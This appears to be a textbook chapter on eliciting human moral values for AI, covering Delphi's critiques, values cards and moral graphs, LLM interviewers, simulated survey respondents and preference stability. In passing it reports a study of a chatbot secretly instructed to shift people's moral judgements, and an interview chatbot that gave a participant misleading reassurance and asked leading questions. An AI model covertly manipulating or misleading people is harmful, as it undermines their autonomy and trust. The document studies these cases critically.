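### Giving Delphi a morality questionnaire

If Delphi can judge cases it has never seen, it must have learned something more general than a list of verdicts. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires through the public website to try to find out what it had learned.

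Fraser and colleagues had to adapt the questions because Delphi couldn't answer on a scale from 1 to 7. One questionnaire has 44 statements about whether morality rests on autonomy, community or divinity. They wrote ten versions of each statement, five about whether an action is right or wrong and five about whether a consideration is relevant. Delphi earned a point for each answer in favour and half a point for each neutral one, so a statement with six answers in favour, two neutral and two against scored 7 out of 10.

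Delphi agreed with all of the concrete statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so Fraser and colleagues added mildly opposed versions, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently Delphi rejected them. They also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and turned each of its nine statements into two scenarios, one where someone follows utilitarianism and one where someone doesn't.

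Autonomy scored highest, followed by divinity and then community. Among the moral foundations, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. On the Oxford scale, Delphi endorsed every action that showed impartial concern for others' welfare and none that harmed some people to help a larger number. This is an extreme version of Ana's profile in the invented example above, and Seakgwa's merged score would not have shown it.

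#### Inconsistent answers

Some of Delphi's answers contradicted each other. It rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society and the statement that such an action may be wrong. The claim that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures scored 10 out of 10, while the same claim about religious traditions scored 3.5.

Fraser and colleagues also used the questionnaire results to predict Delphi's verdicts on well-known cases. The predictions often failed.

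- Delphi opposed harming one person for the sake of others on the questionnaire, so it should have refused to divert the runaway trolley towards one worker. It answered "It's ok". It did reject pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, along with eight similar sacrifices.
- People whose morality centres on autonomy and harm tend not to condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi condemned all five cases of this kind.
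- It labelled 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. People had given these acts very low ratings for wrongness.

Fraser and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated "push him" as more violent than "pull a switch". This would also fit the questionnaire results, because helping strangers sounds kind and torture sounds cruel. A model that responded mostly to the tone of the words would get the same extreme scores on the Oxford scale. The Moral Choice Machine was similarly biased towards pleasant words.

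#### Whose morality it resembles

For the datasets with demographic information, the annotators resembled other crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who tend to be younger, better educated and poorer than other Americans, and are more often white. Earlier research also found that they were more likely to be Democrats and liberals. Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi's scores with psychological findings about such groups. Liberals tend to value care and fairness above the other moral foundations. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to endorse impartial concern for everyone, while Republicans are more likely to accept harm for a greater good. Delphi's profile fits young, educated, liberal Westerners on all these points.

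The match is plausible, but it depends on group averages. None of the datasets recorded the annotators' politics, and nobody gave the annotators these questionnaires. A stronger test would train the same model on judgements from two groups and compare the results.

Fraser and colleagues give an example of how a single verdict can leave out public disagreement. An early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most cases. The new answer may match the views of more Americans than the old one, but neither indicates that Americans are divided.

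### The technical objections and the revisions

Talat and colleagues wrote their critique within weeks of Delphi's release. They call the whole idea of computing moral verdicts a category error, but several of their points are about method and would apply to any model of this type.

#### Different kinds of judgement

Delphi's answers mix moral judgements with other kinds of judgement. Its answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice, and its answer to drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't", which reports a religious rule. The word "should" causes the same confusion, since "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would help me reach my goals, or what the rules require.

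In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. They say they included a wide range of judgements for this reason. This is a fair defence of including judgements about ketchup and manners, but not about allergies. If a model labels a patient's refusal "bad", the hospital needs to know whether that means unwise or morally wrong, because people are generally free to make unwise choices about their own bodies.

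#### Missing context

Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. A one-line description also omits nearly everything a nurse would notice on entering the room, and Delphi cannot request more detail.

Training on more detailed cases helps. In one of the journal version's experiments, training on a mixture of plain and detailed examples gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for plain examples alone, although the plain set was seven times larger. But added details could also mislead the model. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Jiang and colleagues admitted that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, and wrote that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

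#### Majority labels

A dataset that keeps only the majority's verdict loses the minority's. Talat and colleagues aim this criticism partly at a vote among three crowdworkers, which they describe as the source of Norm Bank's labels. According to the journal version of the Delphi paper, that vote was part of the test of Delphi's answers, and the labels came from the source datasets. The criticism still applies after this correction, because Delphi gives one verdict however divided its annotators were.

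The majority view among three people is also a poor guide to what most people think. If 60% of the population considers an act rude, at least two of three randomly chosen people will disagree about 35% of the time (own arithmetic).

#### Sensitivity to wording

Short texts are often ambiguous. Talat and colleagues cite the preprint's own example, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", where the cheeseburger could be the weapon or belong to the victim.

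Small changes in the input could also produce strange patterns in Delphi's verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. A model that took proper account of the cost would have judged amounts far below $15 billion wasteful.

#### Bias, and two attempts to reduce it

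Visitors to the website soon got Delphi to give racist and sexist verdicts. The Allen Institute updated the software and added first a disclaimer, then terms that users had to accept. The preprint had already reported a test for bias, using statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and presented the results as evidence that Delphi generally treated groups fairly. The journal version reported the same kind of test but emphasised the failures.

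The test combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with about 105 of them (1.3%). It did worst on economic status, where it failed 6% of the time, and it made no errors on gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the error rate fell to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between how the world is and how people want it to be. If so, some of the original errors may not reflect prejudice, since a person could deny that North Koreans have a certain right because their government withholds it.

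To train a revised model, Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many about race, gender and other identities. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. Training on these corrections cut the errors from 1.3% to 0.7%. Seeing Delphi's answer first may have made the annotators more inclined to accept it, as the preset sliders may have done in the Moral Machine.

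Another system, DelphiHybrid, adds top-down rules. Jiang and colleagues took the idea of combining rules with people's judgements from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements and later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. The hybrid works in four steps.

1. It rephrases the situation and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
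2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, and adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert.
3. It marks every pair of verdicts that conflict.
4. It chooses which verdicts to keep, and the majority among those decides.

In the fourth step, the system gets 3 points for keeping a verdict on the whole situation and 1 point for keeping a verdict on a part or from a rule. It gets another point for each conflict it removes by dropping one or both of the conflicting verdicts. If Delphi labels an act okay and four rules label it bad, there are four conflicts (own example). Keeping Delphi's verdict and dropping the rules' verdicts scores 3 + 4 = 7. Keeping everything scores 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. Dropping Delphi's verdict scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the system drops it. With three rules instead of four, all three options would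 score 6.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the website and 2% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its main advantage is that a developer can see which rule or verdict led to the result. Jiang and colleagues don't endorse Gert's rules in particular, and a hospital could substitute its own.

### From Delphi to general language models

Developers of chatbots and robots today take a general language model and shape its behaviour with ratings and written principles. Few would build a system like Delphi for this purpose.

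Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A scoring model learns from many such choices, often through the same Bradley-Terry formula that the kidney study used. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

A developer can set out written principles for a model's behaviour in a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A model can then grade or rewrite draft answers by comparing them with the document, and the results become training material. Combining these principles with people's choices resembles the hybrid that Jiang and colleagues recommend, which joins bottom-up learning from people's choices with top-down rules.

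A Delphi annotator recorded a moral judgement, such as that an act was rude. A rater who compares two replies to the daughter on the carers' forum records only a preference. The rater may prefer the second reply for its moral advice, or because it was clearer, kinder or longer, and the score doesn't show which. On the other hand, a general model can ask what the tablets are for, explain both sides, or decline to give a verdict, whereas Delphi had to give one for every input.

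Verdicts also become harder to trace back to anyone, because companies usually keep their ratings private. Researchers can apply to see the Norm Bank and look up who supplied its judgements, as far as the original datasets recorded this.

#### How general models have done in tests

The journal version tested general models on the Norm Bank without giving them any worked examples. GPT-3.5 matched the expected answers 79.4% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 could still make mistakes when the context changed slightly, such as from killing a bear to save a child to killing one to please a child. They conclude that general training does not make a model fully able to predict people's moral judgements.

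The article appeared in 2025, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its score is a poor guide to how the several generations of stronger models since then would do. The test also measures agreement with a particular group of American annotators, so a model could lose marks for making judgements less typical of Americans, or for treating the soy milk as a medical matter. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* has a similar difficulty because it scores models against the Moral Machine's players.

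Some of Delphi's faults came from its format and should be easy to avoid with a general model, which doesn't have to call a strange salad right or wrong, for example. But neither a bigger model nor more ratings from the same people would remove a bias that most raters share. Fraser and colleagues published their prompts along with Delphi's answers, so a hospital could put the same questions to any model it was considering. It could also add its own series of questions, such as one about a patient who has missed one, two, five or ten doses, and check that the verdicts never become more lenient as the number rises.

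### Predicting a spread of judgements

A model can also predict how many people would give each verdict. Lourie and colleagues took this approach with Scruples.

The usual way to train a language model already points in this direction. During training, the model gives each possible answer a probability and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that the annotator chose. Suppose that 60 out of 100 annotators call an act rude and 40 call it okay. If the model gives "rude" a probability of q, its average penalty is

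−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "rude" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 1.85 |

The penalty is lowest when the model predicts 60%, the true share (own example). Talat and colleagues observe that a model that learns this well should roughly reproduce the results of a poll of its annotators. If the software prints only the most likely answer, it hides their disagreement. It can even print the minority view when the majority view is split between several phrases. If "it's rude" has a probability of 30%, "it's impolite" 25% and "it's okay" 45%, the software prints "it's okay", although the two disapproving phrases total 55%.

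The training labels have to preserve the disagreement, though. If a dataset replaces the 100 answers with the majority's verdict, the penalty is lowest when the model gives "rude" a probability of 100%. Asking only a few people about each case is less of a problem, because the model can learn the overall division from thousands of similar cases, even with one answer per case.

Checking the prediction for a single case takes more people, about 96 to estimate a share to within 10 points (own arithmetic). For the difficult questions from Delphi's website, Jiang and colleagues asked five annotators and treated a case as certain if all five agreed. When opinion is split 80 to 20, five randomly chosen people will all agree about a third of the time, so some of the "certain" cases were probably disputed.

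A spread of answers also doesn't show why people differ. They may have different values or have understood an ambiguous sentence differently, or some may have clicked carelessly. Fraser and colleagues mention two methods that keep more of this information. Davani and colleagues trained one model to predict each annotator's answer separately, which would let a hospital see whether nurses and relatives tend to disagree. Ziems and colleagues had annotators attach rules of thumb to a case, and these could conflict. If a patient refuses a tablet, the rules might be "respect a patient's wishes" and "don't let people come to harm". A model that predicts each annotator's answers also comes close to standing in for survey respondents.

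Fraser and colleagues doubt that even a perfect prediction would settle what a machine should do. If 70% of people think an action is right and 30% think it's wrong, the machine still has to act. A robot could at least use the predicted percentage to decide when to involve someone else. It might accept a patient's refusal on its own if the model predicts that at least 90% of people would agree, and fetch a nurse otherwise. The hospital would first have to test the cutoff on real refusals, because if half of them fall below 90%, the robot would call nurses too often.

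## Language models as interviewers and as stand-ins for people

A good interviewer can find out why someone made a moral judgment, but few hospitals could afford to interview a thousand nurses. A language model can ask the questions far more cheaply. Some researchers also use models to answer the questions in place of the people whose values they want to know.

### How a model interviews someone

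An interview about values can have four steps. In this invented example, a hospital's chatbot interviews a nurse.

1. The chatbot opens with a case. A patient with a heart condition refuses her evening tablet. The nurse replies that patients have a right to say no.
2. It asks follow-up questions about the last refusal she accepted and what she looked at before deciding. She says she checked whether the patient was confused.
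3. It drafts a statement of the value: "Accept a refusal if the patient can say what the tablet is for."
4. The nurse corrects the draft. Plenty of patients can't name their tablets, she says, and what matters is whether they know what could happen without them.

Her first answer gave the robot nothing to check. The corrected statement tells it what to ask the patient.

Language models seem to interview about as well as people with little experience. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert interviewer or a language model. The interviews took about the same time, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from the students. Only students in the model's group skipped questions. The model was small enough to run on local computers, which would suit a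 hospital interviewing nurses about patients. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reviews earlier studies, in which models performed much like student interviewers but collected less rich material than experts.

Models may also miss signs of discomfort. In the experiments for *InterviewPlayground* (2026), people often didn't tell the AI interviewer that a question made them uncomfortable, but reported it in a survey afterwards.

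### Values cards

Moral graph elicitation combines such interviews with a vote. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that a word like "honesty" means different things to different people. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, as long as these matter for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it's open and that it's quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value. A values card lists the things that make up a value, under a title and a one-line summary.

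Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant responded with a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the slogan protects, or ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admire. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card.

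### From a slogan to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues published the transcript of one interview, in which a participant answered the abortion question by writing that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot asked about a time when her faith had guided a hard decision. She recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said that her faith had since matured. When the chatbot asked what stood out, she mentioned how scared she had been, how others would feel, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome. She added that the Bible helps her stay on the right path.

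The chatbot then presented a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed four things to pay attention to:

- situations where the user's beliefs guide decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing
- actions that fit the beliefs
- the consequences of not adhering to them.

She approved of the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot answered that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. It asked again, only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no revised card.

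The card gives a model more information than the slogan did, but it is a poor record of what she said. She never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omits her concern for other people's feelings and the restriction she insisted on. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because her card went into a graph meant for training a model that anyone could use. If interviews like hers count towards the 97%, that figure is a better measure of how many people reached a card than of how many got the right one.

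When a participant's new card seemed to express the same value as an existing one, the software showed them the existing card, which was based on someone else's interview. Of these participants, 95% said the card represented them well. This may be because people share values to a surprising degree, or because participants were easily satisfied.

### From cards to a moral graph

Participants then judged which cards described wiser values. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

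Most people would struggle to apply this definition using the two cards alone, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who had moved from one value to the other. In a parenting example, the narrator wants to instil discipline, realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and concludes that curiosity can be a stronger motive. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context. The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

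Klingefjord and colleagues found the leading cards with PageRank, which was invented to rank web pages. A card scores high if other high-scoring cards point to it. For example, 40 of 50 nurses might judge "find out why she refuses" wiser than "respect her refusal", and 6 of 10 might judge "ask someone she trusts to talk to her" wiser than "find out why she refuses" (own example, with PageRank's usual settings).

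| Card | Votes as the wiser card | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Respect her refusal | 0 | 0.18 |
| Find out why she refuses | 40 | 0.34 |
| Ask someone she trusts to talk to her | 6 | 0.47 |

The last card wins with only six votes because it inherits the support of the card it beat. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a few people with relevant experience can raise a value others hadn't thought of. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. However, a handful of voters can decide the result. If one of the six nurses had answered differently, there would have been no majority and no arrow, and "find out why she refuses" would have won.

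Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said its position was fair. In an appendix, they treat this second figure as the share of people who endorsed the wiser card over their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept their card's position as fair and still think their own card is wiser.

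When asked which cards would be wise to apply, participants were as likely to choose cards from the other two questions (38.3%) as cards from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but the result would be the same if the cards were vague enough to suit questions as different as abortion and unfinished homework.

The stories are the weakest part of the method, because each one is written in favor of its own ending. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could influence the graph this way. A hospital could check for this by having the model write each story in both directions and showing each version to half the nurses. If both versions persuade a majority of their readers, the arrow reflects how the story was written.

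### Letting the model choose the next question

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, use interviews to predict a person's judgements on new cases, without producing a statement of that person's values. In their method, generative active task elicitation, GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes a question meant to be as informative as possible, rather than picking one from a fixed pool as in ordinary active learning. Li and colleagues tried three versions, in which GPT-4 asked for verdicts on invented cases, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. GPT-4 then reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the person would say yes to a new case, so nobody has to choose features or fit weights.

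The moral test was about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Of the 121 participants, 91 answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes and 30 had up to five minutes to write a paragraph explaining their view. Everyone then judged new cases. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Methods that learned quickly also scored higher.

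The questions brought out distinctions that a short form could easily miss. One participant saw little wrong with stealing bread from a large company to feed a family, but objected to stealing it to get back at the company.

In the moral test, GPT-4 predicted people's answers better after questioning them than with no information about them. Yes-or-no questions also did better than the written paragraphs, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The article-recommendation test was the only one in which Li and colleagues compared their method with labelling examples, and open questions did significantly better there. They didn't compare it with a fixed questionnaire, so there is no evidence yet that a hospital with a good form would gain accuracy by replacing it.

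Asking about cases may help because people are bad at stating their own rules. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People probably make similar mistakes about moral rules. In the simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, however, choosing questions adaptively made learning more efficient when people's answers contained small random errors, but less efficient when their preferences were very unstable.

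### Does the interviewer steer the answer?

*SparkMe* (2026) defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition, or evaluates the person's answer. By this definition, the chatbot asked several leading questions in the interview about abortion. For example, it asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, although she had mentioned neither effect. She said yes to both, in nearly the same words.

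A chatbot can change people's moral judgements when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then had the participants discuss some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and others with a neutral one. The table gives average ratings for the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions.

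| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

People rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion. Some of the change in ratings could have happened without it. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again. The neutral condition is a poor check on this because its average started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded this explanation.

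Language models may be able to influence people's moral judgements without giving an argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), researchers gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with a reason.

The main reply to this evidence is that a model acting as an interviewer isn't instructed to persuade. Li and colleagues also looked for an influence and found none. People who had talked to GPT-4 judged the test cases much as those who had written a paragraph did. But the check compared only the share of each group that said yes, so it could have missed shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

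A hospital could repeat the check with more people by randomly assigning nurses to the interview or a form, then having all of them judge the same refusals. It could also have a second model search the transcripts for leading questions, as in the SparkMe study.

### Do people accept wording that isn't theirs?

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans in July 2024. In one version, a chatbot sorted each written answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. For a question about why they thought the economy was doing well or badly, 81% of respondents agreed with the chatbot's reading of their answer, while human coders agreed with it in 72% of cases. Among answers for which the chatbot had proposed a category, respondents confirmed 96% and coders 67%.

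Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders thought it applied to between 10% and 40% of answers. This gap suggests that respondents did not simply know better than the coders what they meant. Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to say yes when a chatbot asks them to confirm something. People may be even more tempted to agree when the draft describes their values in flattering prose.

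*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people who chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A model then used each person's conversations to fill in a 57-item values questionnaire on their behalf, and showed them its reasoning. Its answers matched theirs only moderately, yet 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation may sway people's judgement of whether the model is right.

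Follow-up questions also helped in the survey experiment, making people's answers more specific and prompting them to explain themselves more often. The problem is mostly with the final confirmation. The hospital's chatbot could show the nurse two drafts, one of which leaves out a condition she stated, and ask her to choose between them instead of asking "Does this reflect what you value?" If nurses often pick the wrong draft, their approval of the right one is weak evidence that it reflects their values.

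### Models that answer in people's place

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey as if it were a person, often one described in its instructions. In the best-known result in favour of simulated respondents, GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios from psychological studies, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports this finding but disputes that models can replace participants.

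A high correlation means the model puts cases in roughly the right order, but it can still get the size of the majority badly wrong. In this invented example, the correlation is exactly 1.

| Refused medicine | Nurses who would accept | Simulated nurses who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 70% | 90% |
| Sleeping tablet | 60% | 70% |
| Blood-pressure tablet | 50% | 50% |
| Antibiotic | 40% | 30% |
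| Heart drug | 30% | 10% |

A robot that accepts a refusal on its own only when at least 90% of nurses agree should fetch someone in all five cases. If it relied on the simulated nurses, it would accept every refusal of a painkiller, although 30% of real nurses object.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites evidence that language models tend to reduce the variation in people's answers and exaggerate majorities. Its own study of kidney allocation found that models were seldom undecided. If models stood in for the Moral Machine's players, the same fault would distort the results. Players spared the younger side about three quarters of the time, but a model that always chose the more popular side would spare it every time.

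Language models can also miss differences between groups and cultures. *StereoTales* (2026) describes a study with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities, in which models understated the differences within groups even when they matched the average. The model in Yun and colleagues' study overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. A care robot with that bias would probably accept too many refusals from patients who would rather leave such decisions to their family or doctor.

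A model can also match people's moral verdicts but attribute different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character across these cases as people did, but described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Giving the models the participants' demographic profiles and the stories the participants had read changed little. A hospital that used a model to learn why nurses accept a refusal could therefore get an accurate acceptance rate but be misled about the nurses' reasons.

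Language models and people also respond differently to changes in wording. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes experiments in which Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in moral scenarios to shift their meaning. People adjusted their ratings accordingly, but the models gave nearly the same ratings.

More detailed information about each person may help models simulate them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions simulated respondents that researchers built from two-hour interviews with a thousand people. A short label seems much less useful for moral questions. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to answer as a Kantian, a utilitarian or an egoist, but results with these simulated people poorly predicted how well their method worked with real ones. In healthcare, which is relevant to care robots, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that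 models simulated people reliably at some stages of reasoning but deviated systematically on the decisions with consequences.

Simulated respondents may be most useful before a survey starts. The UnexpectedParrots researchers read the models' reasoning to check whether simulated people from different groups understand a question the same way before asking real people. This is cheap, and mistakes do little harm. Schröder and colleagues' results suggest that it will miss some problems, because if a model's answers don't change when the wording does, researchers won't learn from them that the wording matters.

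### Simulated answers and consent

Simulated approval also doesn't give a hospital its patients' permission. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to tell relatives whenever a patient refuses her medicine, and 95% of simulated patients approve. Even if the figure is accurate, no patient has agreed to anything. StereoTales cites an argument that language models can't replace human participants, partly because they lack consent and autonomy. A hospital that relies on the prediction gives a patient no chance to ask what the robot will tell her daughter, to refuse, or to change her mind later.

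Hospitals already act on predictions when a patient can't answer, for instance when relatives say what she would have wanted. A model built from interviews she gave while she was well might add useful evidence. That is a reason to consult the model about patients who can't speak for themselves, with a person responsible for the decision, but hospitals should still ask patients who can answer.

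## Testing whether elicited answers are stable and valid

A hospital should check what it has learned about its nurses' values before a robot acts on it, whether it used a form, a vote or a chatbot. The nurses might answer differently next week, or their answers might have little to do with how they think the robot should treat a patient.

### A test that fits any method

Suppose 100 nurses have each judged 40 refusals of medicine. The hospital can check their answers in five steps.

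1. Repeat some questions. Ten of the 40 come back later in the same session and again two weeks later, and the hospital counts how often each nurse gives the same answer.
2. Vary the wording and order. Half of the repeats swap the two options or describe them differently, for example "leave her without the drug" in place of "accept her refusal". If nurses change their answers more often on these than on the exact repeats, the presentation is influencing them.
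3. Hold out some cases. A model fitted to 30 of a nurse's answers should be able to predict the other ten. It also has to beat a simple guess. If nurses accept 80% of refusals, a program that always predicts "accept" is right 80% of the time.
4. Compare the answers with another measure. An interviewer who hasn't seen a nurse's survey could ask about her reasons and then predict what she chose.
5. Compare the answers with behaviour. Ward records show what the nurses did when real patients refused.

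The steps need small changes for other methods. With a text classifier, annotators would label some posts twice, and the hospital would rephrase others to see whether the program's labels change. With a language model, the hospital would run each case several times in different words. Cronbach's alpha, which Seakgwa reported, compares people's answers to different statements in one sitting, so it can't replace repeating questions.

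In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game that raised questions about privacy, and a few days later they answered ten yes-or-no questions on the same subject. The researchers compared these answers with predictions that a language model made from records of the game. They also tried giving the model less information, to find out what helped. Ten questions are too few to judge the predictions for any one player, since someone guessing at random would get seven or more right 17% of the time (own calculation).

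### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They ran two studies and analysed the answers of participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

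A person's stability on a pair of patients is the percentage of times she made her more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The table gives average stability in the larger study, where the patients differed in expected years of life, elderly dependents, waiting time, ability to work and obesity.

| Pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
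|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| First hard pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second hard pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third hard pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On hard pairs, people departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time. In the smaller study, which used simpler patients, the figure was 5–10%. (The article's abstract gives 10–18%, which is higher than the figures in its tables.) Some of these changes could be reactions to the order on the screen, because it was shuffled and no repeat deliberately kept the original layout.

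Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs, and individual stability on the hard pairs ranged from 50% to 100%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's choices changed. They took longer when they went against their usual choice, at 11–14 seconds on average compared with 9–10. They could also go back after each choice, but did so less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs differed in five features, as all the hard ones did.

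Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and added them up for each patient in a pair. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two totals were closer together (correlation 0.43 between the gap and stability). Some of these people may have been indifferent, in which case switching between patients doesn't mean that their values changed.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs.

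| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of an imaginary person who always follows one rule | 88.6% |

The imaginary person always follows the same rule, so the 11 points missing from her score come from the difficulty of learning a rule from 60 answers. Real people's scores were another 9 points lower, which suggests that the way they decided varied from session to session.

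Boerstler and colleagues' comparison of how often people agree with themselves and with strangers isn't quite fair, because it uses different amounts of data. The models for comparing people with themselves each used a single session of about 60 answers, while the models for comparing strangers used all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. With only about 60 answers each, the models of two strangers would probably have agreed less than 73.4% of the time. This may partly explain why people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising.

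### What instability costs

Suppose a nurse has a settled answer to every case and gives it 85% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her answers in two sessions agree if she gives the settled answer both times or departs from it both times:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

A program that repeats her earlier answers would therefore be right 74.5% of the time. A model can do better by inferring her settled answers from many cases, but even a perfect model would match only 85% of her individual answers, because the remaining 15% are random.

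A hospital can also start from the agreement between sessions. If two sessions agree in a share a of cases, the nurse gives her settled answer in a share

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.745, this gives 0.85 again.

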